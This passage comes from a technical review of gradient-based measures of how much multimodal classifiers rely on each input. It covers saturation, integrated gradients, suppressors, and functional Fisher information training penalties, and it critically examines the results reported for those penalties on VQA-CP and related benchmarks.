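Suppose the image input is a single number $v$ with weight 6. At $v = 1$ and $t = 0$, the probability of "yes" is 0.9975. Setting $v$ to 0 reduces the probability to 0.5 and lowers the log-likelihood by 0.69 nats, so the model's confidence comes entirely from the photograph. Yet the squared gradient of $\log p$ with respect to $v$ is only about 0.0002 at $v = 1$. The table compares this model at the same inputs with two others that have smaller weights.

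| Image weight | Probability of "yes" | Squared gradient, top answer | Squared gradient, average over answers | Loss from setting $v$ to 0 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.036 | 0.059 | 0.22 |
| 2.4 | 0.917 | 0.040 | 0.439 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0002 | 0.089 | 0.69 |

Using the top answer, the model with weight 0.5 looks about 160 times as sensitive as the model with weight 6. The average over answers ranks those two correctly but puts the middle model far above both, because at this input the average falls as the weight rises beyond about 2.4.

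Estimating the average by sampling is also difficult. For the model with weight 6, almost all of the average comes from the answer "no", which has a squared gradient of 35.8 but turns up only about once in 400 draws. In 78% of samples of 100 answers, "no" never appears, and the estimate is 0.0002 instead of 0.089. Summing exactly over the two answers avoids this problem.

The small-noise formula is still accurate for small noise around $v = 1$. But applied to the whole step from 1 to 0, it gives a KL divergence of 0.044 nats, while the true divergence is 0.68. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add that on very confident examples, random variation from training can easily outweigh the small gradient that remains.

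The sensitivity share avoids the problem here because the factor $p(1-p)$ multiplies both modalities' gradients and cancels. If the image weight is 6 and the text weight is 2, the image's share is $36/40$, or 90%, at any level of confidence.

With three or more answers, the factor no longer cancels. The average squared gradient is then the variance of the logit slopes across the answers, weighted by their probabilities, and those slopes can follow different patterns for the two modalities. Suppose a model chooses between "cat", "dog" and "truck". Each unit of the image number $v$ lowers the "truck" logit by 3 and doesn't affect the other two. Each unit of the text number $t$ raises the "cat" logit by 1 and lowers the "dog" logit by 1. At $v = t = 0$, the three answers are equally likely, the sensitivities to image and text are 2 and 0.67, and the image's share is 75%. At $v = 2$ and $t =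 0$, the probability of "truck" has fallen to 0.1%, the sensitivities are 0.011 and 0.999, and the image's share is 1.1%. The image has already made "truck" so unlikely that small changes to $v$ barely affect the probabilities. The text gets nearly all of the share because small changes to $t$ still shift probability between "cat" and "dog", even though $t = 0$ favours neither.

In a deep network, confidence can distort a modality's share even when there are only two possible answers, because the slopes vary between examples. Suppose the image alone decides half the examples, with a slope of 6 and a probability of 0.9975, and the text alone decides the other half, with a slope of 1.4 and a probability of 0.8. If we average the sensitivities over the dataset before taking the share, the image's share is only 22%.

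### Integrating the gradient along a path

One remedy is to add up the gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) require that if two inputs differ in one feature and the model's predictions for them differ, that feature must get some credit. Plain gradients violate this requirement. In their example, a function rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Its gradient at an input of 2 is zero, even though changing the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

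Their method, *integrated gradients*, needs a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image. It averages the gradient of the output $F$ along the straight line from $x'$ to the real input $x$ and multiplies by the distance:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The values for all the inputs add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called *completeness*. In the model with weight 6, take $F = \log p$ and a baseline of $v' = 0$. The slope of $F$ is 3 at the baseline, 0.28 halfway and 0.015 at the real input. Its integral is 0.69 nats, which equals the drop in $\log p$ from setting $v$ to 0. This result is signed and not squared, so it is a different quantity from $S_v$.

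It also takes more computation. Sundararajan and colleagues use between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations per input, where the plain gradient needs one. Using too few evaluations brings saturation back, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out for a single-step approximation. Here, a single evaluation at the real input gives 0.015 nats, while twenty evaluations, at the midpoints of equal steps, give 0.69.

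The harder problem is choosing the baseline. The photograph gets 0.69 nats with $v' = 0$, 6 with $v' = -1$ and 0.046 with $v' = 0.5$. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline to which the model gives a score near zero, and consider a black image the natural choice for recognising objects. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) argues that an explicit baseline can even be an advantage because it makes clear which question the analyst is asking, but warns that an average input may be a state that never occurs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared baselines on 500 ImageNet pictures using DiffID, a quality score on which higher is better. Integrated gradients scored 0.16 with an all-zero image, 0.27 with an image of the average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the picture. Averaging the results over many baselines from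 the dataset, an approach that *FRInGe* (2026) reviews, reduces the dependence on any single baseline.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) correctly objects that integrated gradients still give zero if the whole path from the baseline to the input lies in a flat region. But by completeness, the baseline and the real input then have the same output, so the problem is that the baseline isn't neutral.

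Even a neutral baseline can give a surprising result when either modality would be enough by itself. Suppose the photograph and the text each add 6 to the score. Integrated gradients from $v' = t' = 0$ give each of them 0.35 nats, half of the total. But removing only the photograph raises the loss by only 0.0025 nats, because the text still supports the answer. Integrated gradients divide up the effect of removing both modalities, which is reasonable, but they don't predict the effect of removing just one.

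### Differentiating logits

The softmax causes the saturation in this model, so one could differentiate a logit instead. If the "no" logit is fixed at zero, the "yes" logit is $s$, and its slope with respect to $v$ is 6 at every level of confidence.

Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding the same function of the input to all the logits can change their gradients without changing any of the probabilities. Take the model with an image weight of 6 and a text weight of 2, and subtract $6v$ from both logits. The "yes" logit becomes $2t$ and the "no" logit becomes $-6v$. The probabilities stay the same, but the image's share of the squared "yes" gradient falls from 90% to 0%. Training on the usual loss can't correct this, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. The image's share of the squared log-probability gradient stays at 90%, because the shift cancels out.

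Although logit gradients can be anything, those of ordinary image classifiers often highlight sensible parts of the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this happens because the logits of a trained network also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, by training one network to improve that implicit model and another to worsen it. They used each network's gradients to choose the least important pixels, replaced those pixels, and measured the accuracy of a standard network. The standard network stayed most accurate when the pixels were chosen using the improved network's gradients, less accurate when they were chosen using its own, and least accurate when they were chosen using the worsened network's. So logit gradients can be informative in practice, but part of what they show may be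 how typical an image looks for its class, which need not affect the choice between classes.

In logistic regression, using the difference between the two logits avoids both problems. Adding the same amount to both logits leaves the difference unchanged, and its slope is 6 however confident the model is. With many answers, though, someone has to choose which two to compare, and the link to the KL divergence is lost.

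Log-probability gradients have a weakness too, since they can change a lot when the loss barely changes. Srinivas and Fleuret show this by adding a fast, tiny ripple, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by 10. The small-noise formula holds for such a model only when the noise is much smaller than the ripple's wavelength of about 0.0006.

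### Duplicated inputs

Suppose the text always repeats what the photograph shows, so that $v = t$ on every real example. Models with weights $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ then compute the same score on every real example, so no test on real data can distinguish them, but the image's sensitivity shares are 100%, 0% and 50%. Correcting for the variance of the inputs doesn't help, because the two variances are equal. Nonlinear classifiers have the same problem. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that, for any classifier whose data occupy only a few of the directions in its input space, there is another with the same outputs on all the data and almost any chosen gradients.

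The training method determines which of the three models results. Ridge regression adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 1 for the first two models and 0.5 for the third, so ridge gives the two inputs equal weights, slightly smaller than the third model's. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which is the same for all three models, so it doesn't favour any of them. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proves that, in squared-error regression, any strictly convex penalty gives identical inputs identical weights. Lecture slides by Zou give a bound that also forces these weights to be equal for a family of classification losses, including the logistic loss.

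Without a penalty, the result depends on the starting weights. Since $v = t$ on every example, each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so their difference stays constant. Weights that start equal stay equal. But if the image weight starts at 0.4 and the text weight at −0.4, and training brings their sum to 1, they end at 0.9 and 0.1. The image's share is then 99%, though another random seed could have given that share to the text.

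*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly correlated and equally good models rank them differently, no ranking can at once describe the individual model correctly, stay the same after retraining and put every pair of inputs in order. The paper also surveys 77 public datasets using SHAP, a popular method for dividing credit among inputs, and finds unstable rankings in 68% of them. It recommends averaging the importance scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties where the inputs are interchangeable. For duplicated inputs, that would give a tie between image and text. A tie describes the training procedure fairly, but anyone deploying the model with weights $(1, 0)$ needs to know that it ignores the text.

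*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) studies how much models rely on each input across the set of all models whose expected loss is within a fixed margin of a reference model's. Here, that set contains all three models, and the image's share ranges from 0% to 100%.

The three models give different answers when the inputs disagree. If $t$ stays at 1 and the photograph is replaced by one with $v = -1$, the probability of "yes" becomes 0.27, 0.73 and 0.5 respectively. The sensitivity shares correctly show which input each model would follow. The total sensitivity is half as large for the third model as for the other two, because independent noise in the two inputs partly averages out. The shares can't show which modality the task requires, since either would be enough.

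### Suppressors

A modality can also have a large gradient when, on its own, it contains no information about the answer. Let $y$ be 1 if the kitchen is new and −1 if it is old. The brightness of the photograph depends on the kitchen and on the weather $d$, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the text mentions only the weather:

$$v = y + d, \qquad t = d.$$

The photograph alone determines the answer only when $v$ is 2 or −2. Half the time $v$ is 0 and the model has to guess, so its accuracy is 75%. The text alone gives 50%, which is chance. Using both gives 100%, because $v - t = y$. The best weights are therefore $(1, -1)$, up to a common scale, and the text accounts for half of the sensitivity. Statisticians call an input like $t$ a *suppressor*, because the model uses it to remove a disturbance from another input.

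Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned brain researchers about this in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One electrode may pick up both a brain signal and the heartbeat, and a second only the heartbeat. A surgeon who read the classifier's weights as a map of where the signal comes from might cut in the wrong place. In another of their examples, the first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct class and the second 0.04, but the best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, so the second channel's sensitivity share is 80%. Correcting for the variances reduces that share to about 16%, which is still well above zero.

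*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) works out the general two-input case. If the noise in the informative input has standard deviation $s_1$, the noise in the suppressor has standard deviation $s_2$, and their correlation is $c$, the ratio of the suppressor's weight to the informative input's weight is $-c s_1/s_2$. Squaring this gives the ratio of their sensitivities, which grows without limit as the suppressor becomes less noisy at a fixed correlation. Wilming and colleagues argue that people told that an input is "important" assume it is statistically related to the answer, so a method that credits a suppressor misleads them. Integrated gradients also credit suppressors, as does measuring the loss of accuracy after scrambling an input, so removal experiments would not expose the problem. Earlier simulations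 in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same for many methods, though the paper notes that the effect in real applications is hard to estimate.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues propose replacing the weights with the *activation pattern*, which is the covariance between each input and the model's output. In the kitchen example the output is $y$, so the photograph gets 1 and the text gets 0. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to nonlinear models by first fitting a linear approximation around each example. It reports fewer false positives on a benchmark with known answers.

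The reply is that the model does depend on the text. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that measures true to the model and measures true to the data are both legitimate, and that the choice depends on the question. On loan data, they set each applicant's most important features to average values. This lowered the model's predicted risk of default far more when they had ranked the features by a measure true to the model. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, a measure true to the data found more of the 40. But measures true to the data can credit inputs that the model does not use. In a health dataset, one of them credited body mass index, which the model did not include, because it is correlated with inputs that the model did use. The activation pattern would likewise give the duplicated image and text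 inputs equal credit in all three models.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, question what it means to say that a model "uses" a suppressor. The kitchen model's score is statistically independent of the weather. If the weather changes, the photograph and the text change together and the score stays the same. But if someone edits only the text, the score moves by the full amount of the edit. Squared gradients measure sensitivity to this second kind of change, which matters to an auditor worried about missing or manipulated inputs. They don't show why the model depends on an input. In a hiring model, a large gradient for an applicant's sex might mean that the model discriminates, or that it is removing the effect of sex from its other inputs. *Feature salience* (2026) likewise concludes that attributions alone cannot distinguish a suppressor from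 a shortcut, a misleading cue that the model has learned to exploit.

However, requiring an important input to be related to the answer on its own would rule out too much in a multimodal model. Suppose that half the pictures show a cat and half a dog, and that the question is "Is this a cat?" or "Is this a dog?", at random. Neither the picture nor the question alone predicts the correct answer better than chance, but together they determine it, so a model that ignored the picture would be guessing. Such interactions are the normal case in answering questions about pictures, but Wilming and colleagues leave them to future work.

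## Training a classifier to use every modality: functional Fisher information

A classifier can learn to ignore a modality it needs because another modality makes the training data easier to fit. Gat and colleagues, whose Poincaré bound was discussed under linear regression, tried to prevent this in 2020 by adding input gradients to the training loss. Their work introduced squared gradients to multimodal learning under the name *functional Fisher information*. The quantity they compute is related to $S_m$ but differs from it in ways that affect what their experiments can show.

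### Functional entropy and its bound

Take a function $f$ of the input that is never negative, and add Gaussian noise to the input. The *functional entropy* of $f$ measures how much its value varies:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(f) = \mathbb{E}[f(z)\ln f(z)] - \mathbb{E}[f(z)]\,\ln \mathbb{E}[f(z)],$$

where $z$ is the noisy input. The entropy is zero if $f$ is constant. If $f$ equals 1 half the time and 3 the other half, it is 0.26. For small variations it is approximately the variance divided by twice the mean, which gives 0.25 in this example. Despite its name, functional entropy doesn't measure how evenly a model divides its attention between modalities. A model with a single input can have a large one.

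Functional entropy is hard to estimate because it contains the logarithm of an average over noisy inputs. The *log-Sobolev inequality* avoids this problem by bounding the entropy with gradients. For noise of variance 1,

$$\mathrm{Ent}(f) \le \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\lVert \nabla f(z)\rVert^2}{f(z)}\right].$$

The expectation on the right is the functional Fisher information. It is the quantity in the Poincaré inequality with an extra division by $f$.

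To separate the modalities, Gat and colleagues use a property called *tensorization*. If the noise in each modality is independent of the noise in the others, then

$$\mathrm{Ent}(f) \le \sum_m \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Ent}_m(f)\big],$$

where $\mathrm{Ent}_m$ is the entropy that comes from adding noise to modality $m$ while the other inputs stay fixed. The log-Sobolev inequality then bounds each term by the squared gradient for that modality alone. For $f = e^{av + bt}$, with one number $v$ for the image and one number $t$ for the text, both inequalities are equalities, and the two terms are in the ratio $a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(v)$ to $b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(t)$. These are the variance-corrected sensitivities from the linear regression, up to a common factor.

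The variances appear because the noise need not have variance 1. Gat, Calderon and colleagues derive the general form by a change of variables in *A Functional Information Perspective on Model Interpretation* (2022). Noise with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is standard noise multiplied by a square root of $\Sigma$, so the chain rule replaces $\lVert \nabla f \rVert^2$ with $\nabla f^\top \Sigma\, \nabla f$. For noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate, the bound is therefore $\sigma^2/2$ times the functional Fisher information.

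The 2020 paper states the inequality correctly for unit variance, but the bound it uses for training omits both the variance and the factor of one half. The paper's Poincaré bound also omits the variance. Without the two factors, the training bound holds in general only if the noise variance is at most 2. For example, when $f = e^x$ and the noise variance is 4, the true entropy is twice the supposed upper bound.

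A missing constant would do no harm if it were the same for every modality, because the penalty weight could absorb it. But modalities differ in variance and units, so just rescaling the pixels could make a method meant to balance the modalities treat the image as severely underused. Scaling every input to unit variance first would remove most of this problem.

### Which function they differentiate

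Gat and colleagues define $f(z)$ as the cross-entropy between the model's predictions at the noisy input $z$ and at the original input $x$, rather than as the probability of an answer or its logarithm. Like $S_m$ with sampled outputs, this $f$ doesn't use the correct answer.

Cross-entropy weights the logarithms of one distribution by the probabilities of another, and neither order gives $S_m$. If the weights come from the original prediction, the gradient at $z = x$ is zero, for the same reason that the log-likelihood gradient averages to zero over the model's own outputs. The measure is then nonzero only because the noise moves $z$ away from $x$. If the weights come from the noisy prediction, $f$ is constant whenever a yes-or-no model's original prediction is 50%, so the measure is zero however steeply the model's output changes with the input. In logistic regression, the average squared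 gradient is largest at 50%.

The 2022 paper, which uses functional Fisher information to explain finished models, takes $f$ to be the probability of a particular answer. That choice leads straight back to the input Fisher information:

$$\sum_y \frac{\lVert \nabla p(y \mid z)\rVert^2}{p(y \mid z)} = \sum_y p(y \mid z)\,\lVert \nabla \log p(y \mid z)\rVert^2.$$

Summed over answers, its measure is the expected squared-gradient sensitivity, averaged over noisy copies of each example.

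### The training penalty

Write $I_m$ for the functional Fisher information of modality $m$ in the 2020 paper. The training loss for an example is

$$-\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_m \frac{1}{I_m},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the inverse, the penalty acts mainly on the modality with the smallest value. If the image has a value of 0.1 and the text 10, doubling the image's value lowers the sum of inverses by 5, while doubling the text's lowers it by only 0.05. A second version replaces functional entropy with variance and uses the Poincaré inequality. It drops the division by $f$, which leaves the plain squared gradient of the cross-entropy.

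The inequality only gives an upper bound on functional entropy, and raising the bound need not raise the entropy. The method is therefore not guaranteed to maximise functional entropy, although Gat and colleagues describe it that way. A network could satisfy the penalty by adding a fine ripple to its output, like the one Srinivas and Fleuret added to a loss. Finding out whether networks do something like this in practice would take a test other than measuring $I_m$ again after training.

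The penalty also assumes that every modality should have some influence. A NeurIPS reviewer asked what happens if one modality duplicates part of another, or is purely random. The linear models suggest an answer if we replace $I_m$ with $S_m$. For duplicated inputs whose weights must add up to 1, the sum of inverses is smallest when the weights are equal, so the model uses both copies. This makes it less dependent on either one without reducing accuracy.

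The penalty causes more trouble when a modality is random. Suppose the text is noise with variance 1, the price has a noise variance of 1, and the text's weight is $b$. The text adds $b^2/2$ to the expected loss, and the penalty adds $\lambda/b^2$. The total is smallest at $b^2 = \sqrt{2\lambda}$, so even $\lambda = 0.01$ produces a weight of 0.38 and raises the mean squared error by 14%. The model can't ignore the text completely at any positive $\lambda$, because the penalty is infinite at $b = 0$.

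### The experiments

The largest improvement came on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colours reveal the correct label during training. Gat and colleagues treated colour and shape as two modalities and tested the classifier on grey-scale digits, where only shape is left. At the end of training, its accuracy was 41.11% without the penalty and 96.17% with it.

Without the penalty, the functional Fisher information for shape was close to zero, which fits the poor result on grey-scale digits. But accuracy on those digits was still well above the 10% or so expected from guessing, so the classifier relied substantially on shape despite having almost no measured shape information.

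The ordinary classifier had also reached 98.31% on the grey-scale digits earlier in training, before its accuracy collapsed. It had learned to use shape, then lost the ability as it relied more on colour. Stopping training at the right moment would have given higher accuracy than the penalty, and another reviewer noted that early stopping did about as well as the penalty on most of the datasets. But the penalty works without grey-scale validation images, whereas early stopping needs them to find the right moment, and someone who had them would already know about the problem.

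SocialIQ consists of videos of social situations with questions and candidate answers. Accuracy after convergence rose from 63.91% to 67.93%. A classifier that sees only the answers beats chance by about 6 points in this setup, so the ordinary model had an easy shortcut. A reviewer observed from the paper's plots that even with the penalty, the model used the questions much less than the images and answers, so the penalty evidently doesn't make the model use all modalities equally.

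Dogs and Cats tests whether a classifier can still tell the two animals apart when their colouring no longer matches the species as it did in training. The photograph is the only modality, so the penalty can only make the classifier more sensitive to its input as a whole. One reviewer called the gains across the datasets consistent, if sometimes modest. Improvement on a task with a single modality suggests that at least part of the method's benefit does not come from balancing modalities.

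The remaining test used VQA-CPv2, a collection of questions about pictures in which the usual answer to each type of question differs between training and test. Gat and colleagues added the penalty to LMH, a method that already discourages answers guessed from the question alone. Accuracy rose from 52.05% to 54.55%, mostly because accuracy on questions with numerical answers rose from 31.12% to 49.16%. Accuracy fell on the broad "other" category. One reviewer was concerned that performance also dropped on questions such as those beginning "is this person", which require the model to recognise objects and relations. If the penalty simply made the model rely more on the picture, performance on these questions should have improved.

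A gain on numerical questions is also weak evidence on this dataset. *VQA-CP*'s designers assigned combinations of question type and answer to either the training or the test set. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) shows that, as a result, answers that are common in training tend to be rare in the test set. Methods that invert the training frequencies can therefore score well without understanding the pictures any better. The paper also found that accuracy on yes-or-no and numerical questions depends heavily on the choice of settings and when training stops. Many researchers made these choices using the test set, because the dataset has no official validation set.

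In all three multimodal comparisons, models trained with the penalty were more accurate under changed conditions. These results concern the training method, and Gat and colleagues did not check across a varied set of models whether $I_m$ predicted how much each model depended on each modality. Training had pushed $I_m$ up directly, so a high value afterwards shows mainly that the optimisation worked. The grey-scale test is the best independent evidence, since it removes a modality outright and doesn't involve gradients.

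### Gains without grounding

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) more directly challenges the idea that such gains come from using the picture. It examines HINT and SCR, two methods that train a model to be more sensitive to the parts of a picture that people consider relevant. Both define sensitivity as the sum of the entries in the gradient of an answer's probability with respect to a region of the picture. Positive and negative entries can cancel in this signed sum, unlike in $S_m$.

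Shrestha and colleagues trained separate versions of each method with relevant, irrelevant and randomly chosen regions. They used UpDn, a standard question-answering model, as the baseline.

| Training on VQA-CPv2 | HINT, test accuracy | SCR, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant regions | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random regions, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random regions, redrawn every epoch | 48.1% | 49.2% |

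The baseline scored 40.1%, so pointing the model at the wrong part of the picture worked as well as pointing it at the right part. The differences between the versions were not statistically significant, and the versions got the same questions right or wrong about 90% of the time or more.

Shrestha and colleagues propose that the methods all worked by making the model forget which answers were common in training. This would explain why accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% for the baseline to 73.9% for HINT and 75.9% for SCR with relevant regions. To test the idea, they added a penalty that pushes the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero and uses no information about the picture. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the training data gave 48.9% accuracy on the test set. On the ordinary VQAv2 dataset, where the same answers are common in training and testing, HINT and SCR lowered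 accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

They did not test the method by Gat and colleagues, but its gain on VQA-CPv2 could have the same cause, since a penalty that competes with the main loss may also make the model fit the training answers less closely. A control like theirs would help to decide, for example by rewarding sensitivity to a mismatched picture and checking whether the gain on numerical questions remains. After review, Gat and colleagues added results for VQAv2, which one reviewer accepted as an answer to the concern about overcorrection. If those results come from retraining on VQAv2, they are weaker evidence about the VQA-CPv2 model than they might seem, because *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* found that a method can behave quite differently when the training answers are more balanced.

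The negative finding has limits. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that the image features used in such experiments often don't contain the objects the question is about. A model can't benefit from attending to the correct region if the features for that region are wrong. When Reich and Schultz corrected these conditions, the grounding methods became much more effective. So Shrestha and colleagues show that higher sensitivity and higher accuracy can occur together without grounding, but not that training for grounding is futile.

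### Penalising gradients instead

An older method uses squared gradients for the opposite purpose. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, ask a person to mark the inputs that a model should ignore, then penalise the model's gradients for those inputs:

$$\lambda_1 \sum_{d\ \text{marked}} \left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d} \sum_k \log p_k\right)^2.$$

The inner sum runs over all possible answers $k$, so this also differs from $S_m$. In logistic regression, the gradient inside the brackets is $(1-2p)\,a$, which is zero at $p = 0.5$ and approaches the size of $a$ as the model becomes confident. For the model with weight 6 and a probability of 0.9975, the squared gradient is 35.6, while the average over answers is 0.089. Ross and colleagues largely avoid saturation by adding the log-probabilities before differentiating, but their measure can miss reliance on an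 input when the model is undecided. They chose the sum because it gave slightly more stable results than the log-probability of the top answer.

They tested the penalty on Decoy MNIST, in which every digit has a small grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade reveals the digit in the training set but is random in the test set. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% on the test set. Penalising the gradients for the patches raised test accuracy to about 96%, which is what the same kind of network achieves on normal digits. They also combined flower and tumour measurements in one dataset. Removing the flower measurements at test time lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%, but had almost no effect on networks trained with the penalty.

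Ross and colleagues considered rewarding large gradients for relevant inputs but decided against it. They argue that these gradients should often be small when a model is confident, and that nobody knows in advance how large they should be. Both objections apply to Gat and colleagues' penalty.

The Poincaré inequality also supports shrinking gradients more than enlarging them, because it gives a guarantee only when gradients are small. Even that guarantee can fail for inputs that take discrete values, such as the ten shades of the patches in Decoy MNIST. A network could in principle have zero gradient at all ten shades and still respond differently to each. The test accuracy indicates that this did not happen.

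The method by Ross and colleagues requires labels marking which inputs are misleading, while Gat and colleagues' method needs no such labels but assumes that every modality is worth using. *Right for Better Reasons*, a follow-up to Ross and colleagues, objects that input gradients only approximate the boundary between a model's decisions. It instead constrains *influence functions*, which estimate how much individual training examples affect a prediction.

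### What has become of the idea

The 2022 paper tested functional Fisher information as an explanation, which the 2020 experiments had not done. It ranked the pixels, words or moments of sound in each example, masked them from the least to the most important, and recorded how often the model kept its original prediction. The score is this frequency averaged over different amounts of masking, and a higher score means a better ranking. The comparison included SmoothGradSQ, which averages plain squared gradients over noisy copies of the input. On spoken commands, functional Fisher information scored 76.28 and SmoothGradSQ scored 39.40. The scores were 65.06 and 58.35 on small photographs, and 79.36 and 76.26 on film reviews.

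The improvement came mostly from the covariance matrix. Without it, the new method ranked pixels almost exactly as SmoothGradSQ did, with a rank correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.13 when the matrix was included. Dividing by $f$ therefore made little difference, which may also explain why the variance-based penalty in the 2020 paper performed nearly as well as the entropy-based one.

On a transformer, the method gave the words of a review scores that differed only in the fifth significant digit. All of these tests compare features within one modality, so they don't show that the measure can compare an image with a text.

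*Reducing Unimodal Bias in Multi-Modal Semantic Segmentation with Multi-Scale Functional Entropy Regularization* (Zheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) also uses the training penalty, for models that label every pixel of a street scene using several vehicle sensors. One part of the penalty uses the cross-entropy between the prediction and the correct labels. For a single label, that gives the squared gradient of the log-likelihood, divided by the loss. This is much closer to $S_m$ with observed outputs. Another part applies a similar penalty to features inside the network.

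On the MUSES dataset, they trained their model with an ordinary camera, an event camera (which records changes in brightness) and lidar (which measures distance with lasers), then tested it with some sensors missing. The scores below give the percentage overlap between predicted and true regions for their model and for Any2Seg, the competing method with the best average.

| Sensors available | Zheng and colleagues | Any2Seg |
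|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 60.33 | 44.40 |
| Event camera only | 33.15 | 3.17 |
| Lidar only | 42.59 | 22.33 |
| All three | 47.89 | 50.00 |

Their model performs far better when sensors are missing but slightly worse when all of them work. On DELIVER, a synthetic dataset with four sensors, the drop is larger, with a score of 51.65 using all sensors against 68.25 for Any2Seg. On MUSES, the penalised model does better with the camera alone than with all three sensors, because it combines them by simple averaging and the weaker ones lower the result. Making the sensors' influence more equal helps when sensors fail, but it is a poor way to combine sensors of unequal quality.

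The penalty's contribution to the robustness is less clear. In a comparison with two sensors, the average score was 42.60 without a penalty, 42.89 with the original 2020 penalty applied directly, and 50.44 with the full version. But in separate runs that varied the penalty's strength, the score was already 48.48 at zero strength and reached 49.89 at the best setting. Zheng and colleagues also leave out sensors at random during training, which could account for much of the rest of the robustness.

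*Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning* (2025) questions whether balance is the right aim. It argues that a modality's contribution should be inversely proportional to its variance, so that less reliable modalities count for less. The well-fitted linear model that received a noisy photograph behaves this way, and a penalty on the inverse of each sensitivity discourages that behaviour.

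Newer balancing methods mostly estimate reliance without input gradients. *Balancing Multimodal Learning via Functional Progress* (2026) describes several that compare the modalities' contributions to the prediction or train a separate classifier for each modality. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (Shikada, Osamura and colleagues, 2026) uses the network's attention weights to find the dominant modality, then hides it in some training examples. It also rewards an even spread of attention across modalities. When the cameras cut out at random, a robot trained this way completed 15 of 30 attempts, compared with 2 after ordinary training. With the cameras working, the totals were 15 and 14, although the robot failed all five attempts to close a zipper with the new method and succeeded in three with ordinary training.

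*MSCR* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measures reliance by shuffling one modality's features among the examples in a batch and recording how far the prediction moves. The perceptual score, a later measure from some of the researchers behind the 2020 paper, works in much the same way. Shuffling makes a finite change to the features, so saturation is less of a problem. Training teaches each modality's encoder to increase its own effect on the prediction, while teaching the network that combines the features not to depend too heavily on any one modality. Chen, Wen and colleagues call their measure a proxy for reliance. They add a separate reward for predictions that beat the average of the single-modality ones, because lowering sensitivity doesn't by itself make a model combine its inputs.

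## Comparing image and text gradients in vision-language models

A vision-language model generates text one token at a time, so researchers can measure the image gradient at each token and compare it with the gradients for the question and for the tokens already generated. Some have taken these comparisons as evidence of *language bias*, meaning that the model relies on patterns learned from text instead of using the image. But the result depends heavily on how researchers combine the gradients of hundreds of tokens.

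### Caption generators, word by word

In *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models*, Tanti (2019) studied recurrent networks that generate image captions. A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time and summarizes the words so far in a single vector. A separate image network turned each picture into a vector of 4,096 numbers. Tanti fed human-written captions to the trained models and, at each position, took the probability of the model's most likely next word. He differentiated that probability with respect to the image vector and averaged the absolute values of the derivatives.

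The image gradient peaked at the second and last words, which are usually nouns in these captions. Tanti finds this plausible because nouns tend to name visible objects, which the image network had learned to recognise, whereas a verb probably depends more on the surrounding words. The gradient also tended to fall towards the end of the caption, which he attributes to the model having more text from which to predict the next word.

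He differentiated the probability $p$ itself, and by the chain rule its gradient is $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$. If two positions have equal log-probability gradients but top probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, his measure is nine times larger at the second. The heights of the peaks therefore depend partly on the model's confidence at each position.

Tanti also ran into the problem of units when he compared four ways of connecting the image to the network. One of these, init-inject, uses the image to set the recurrent network's initial state, and it had a far larger image gradient than the others. It was the only design that scaled the image vector to a standard length. This made the vector's entries very small, and training compensated with large weights. When he took the gradient after those weights instead of before them, most of the gap disappeared, although init-inject still had the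 largest gradient.

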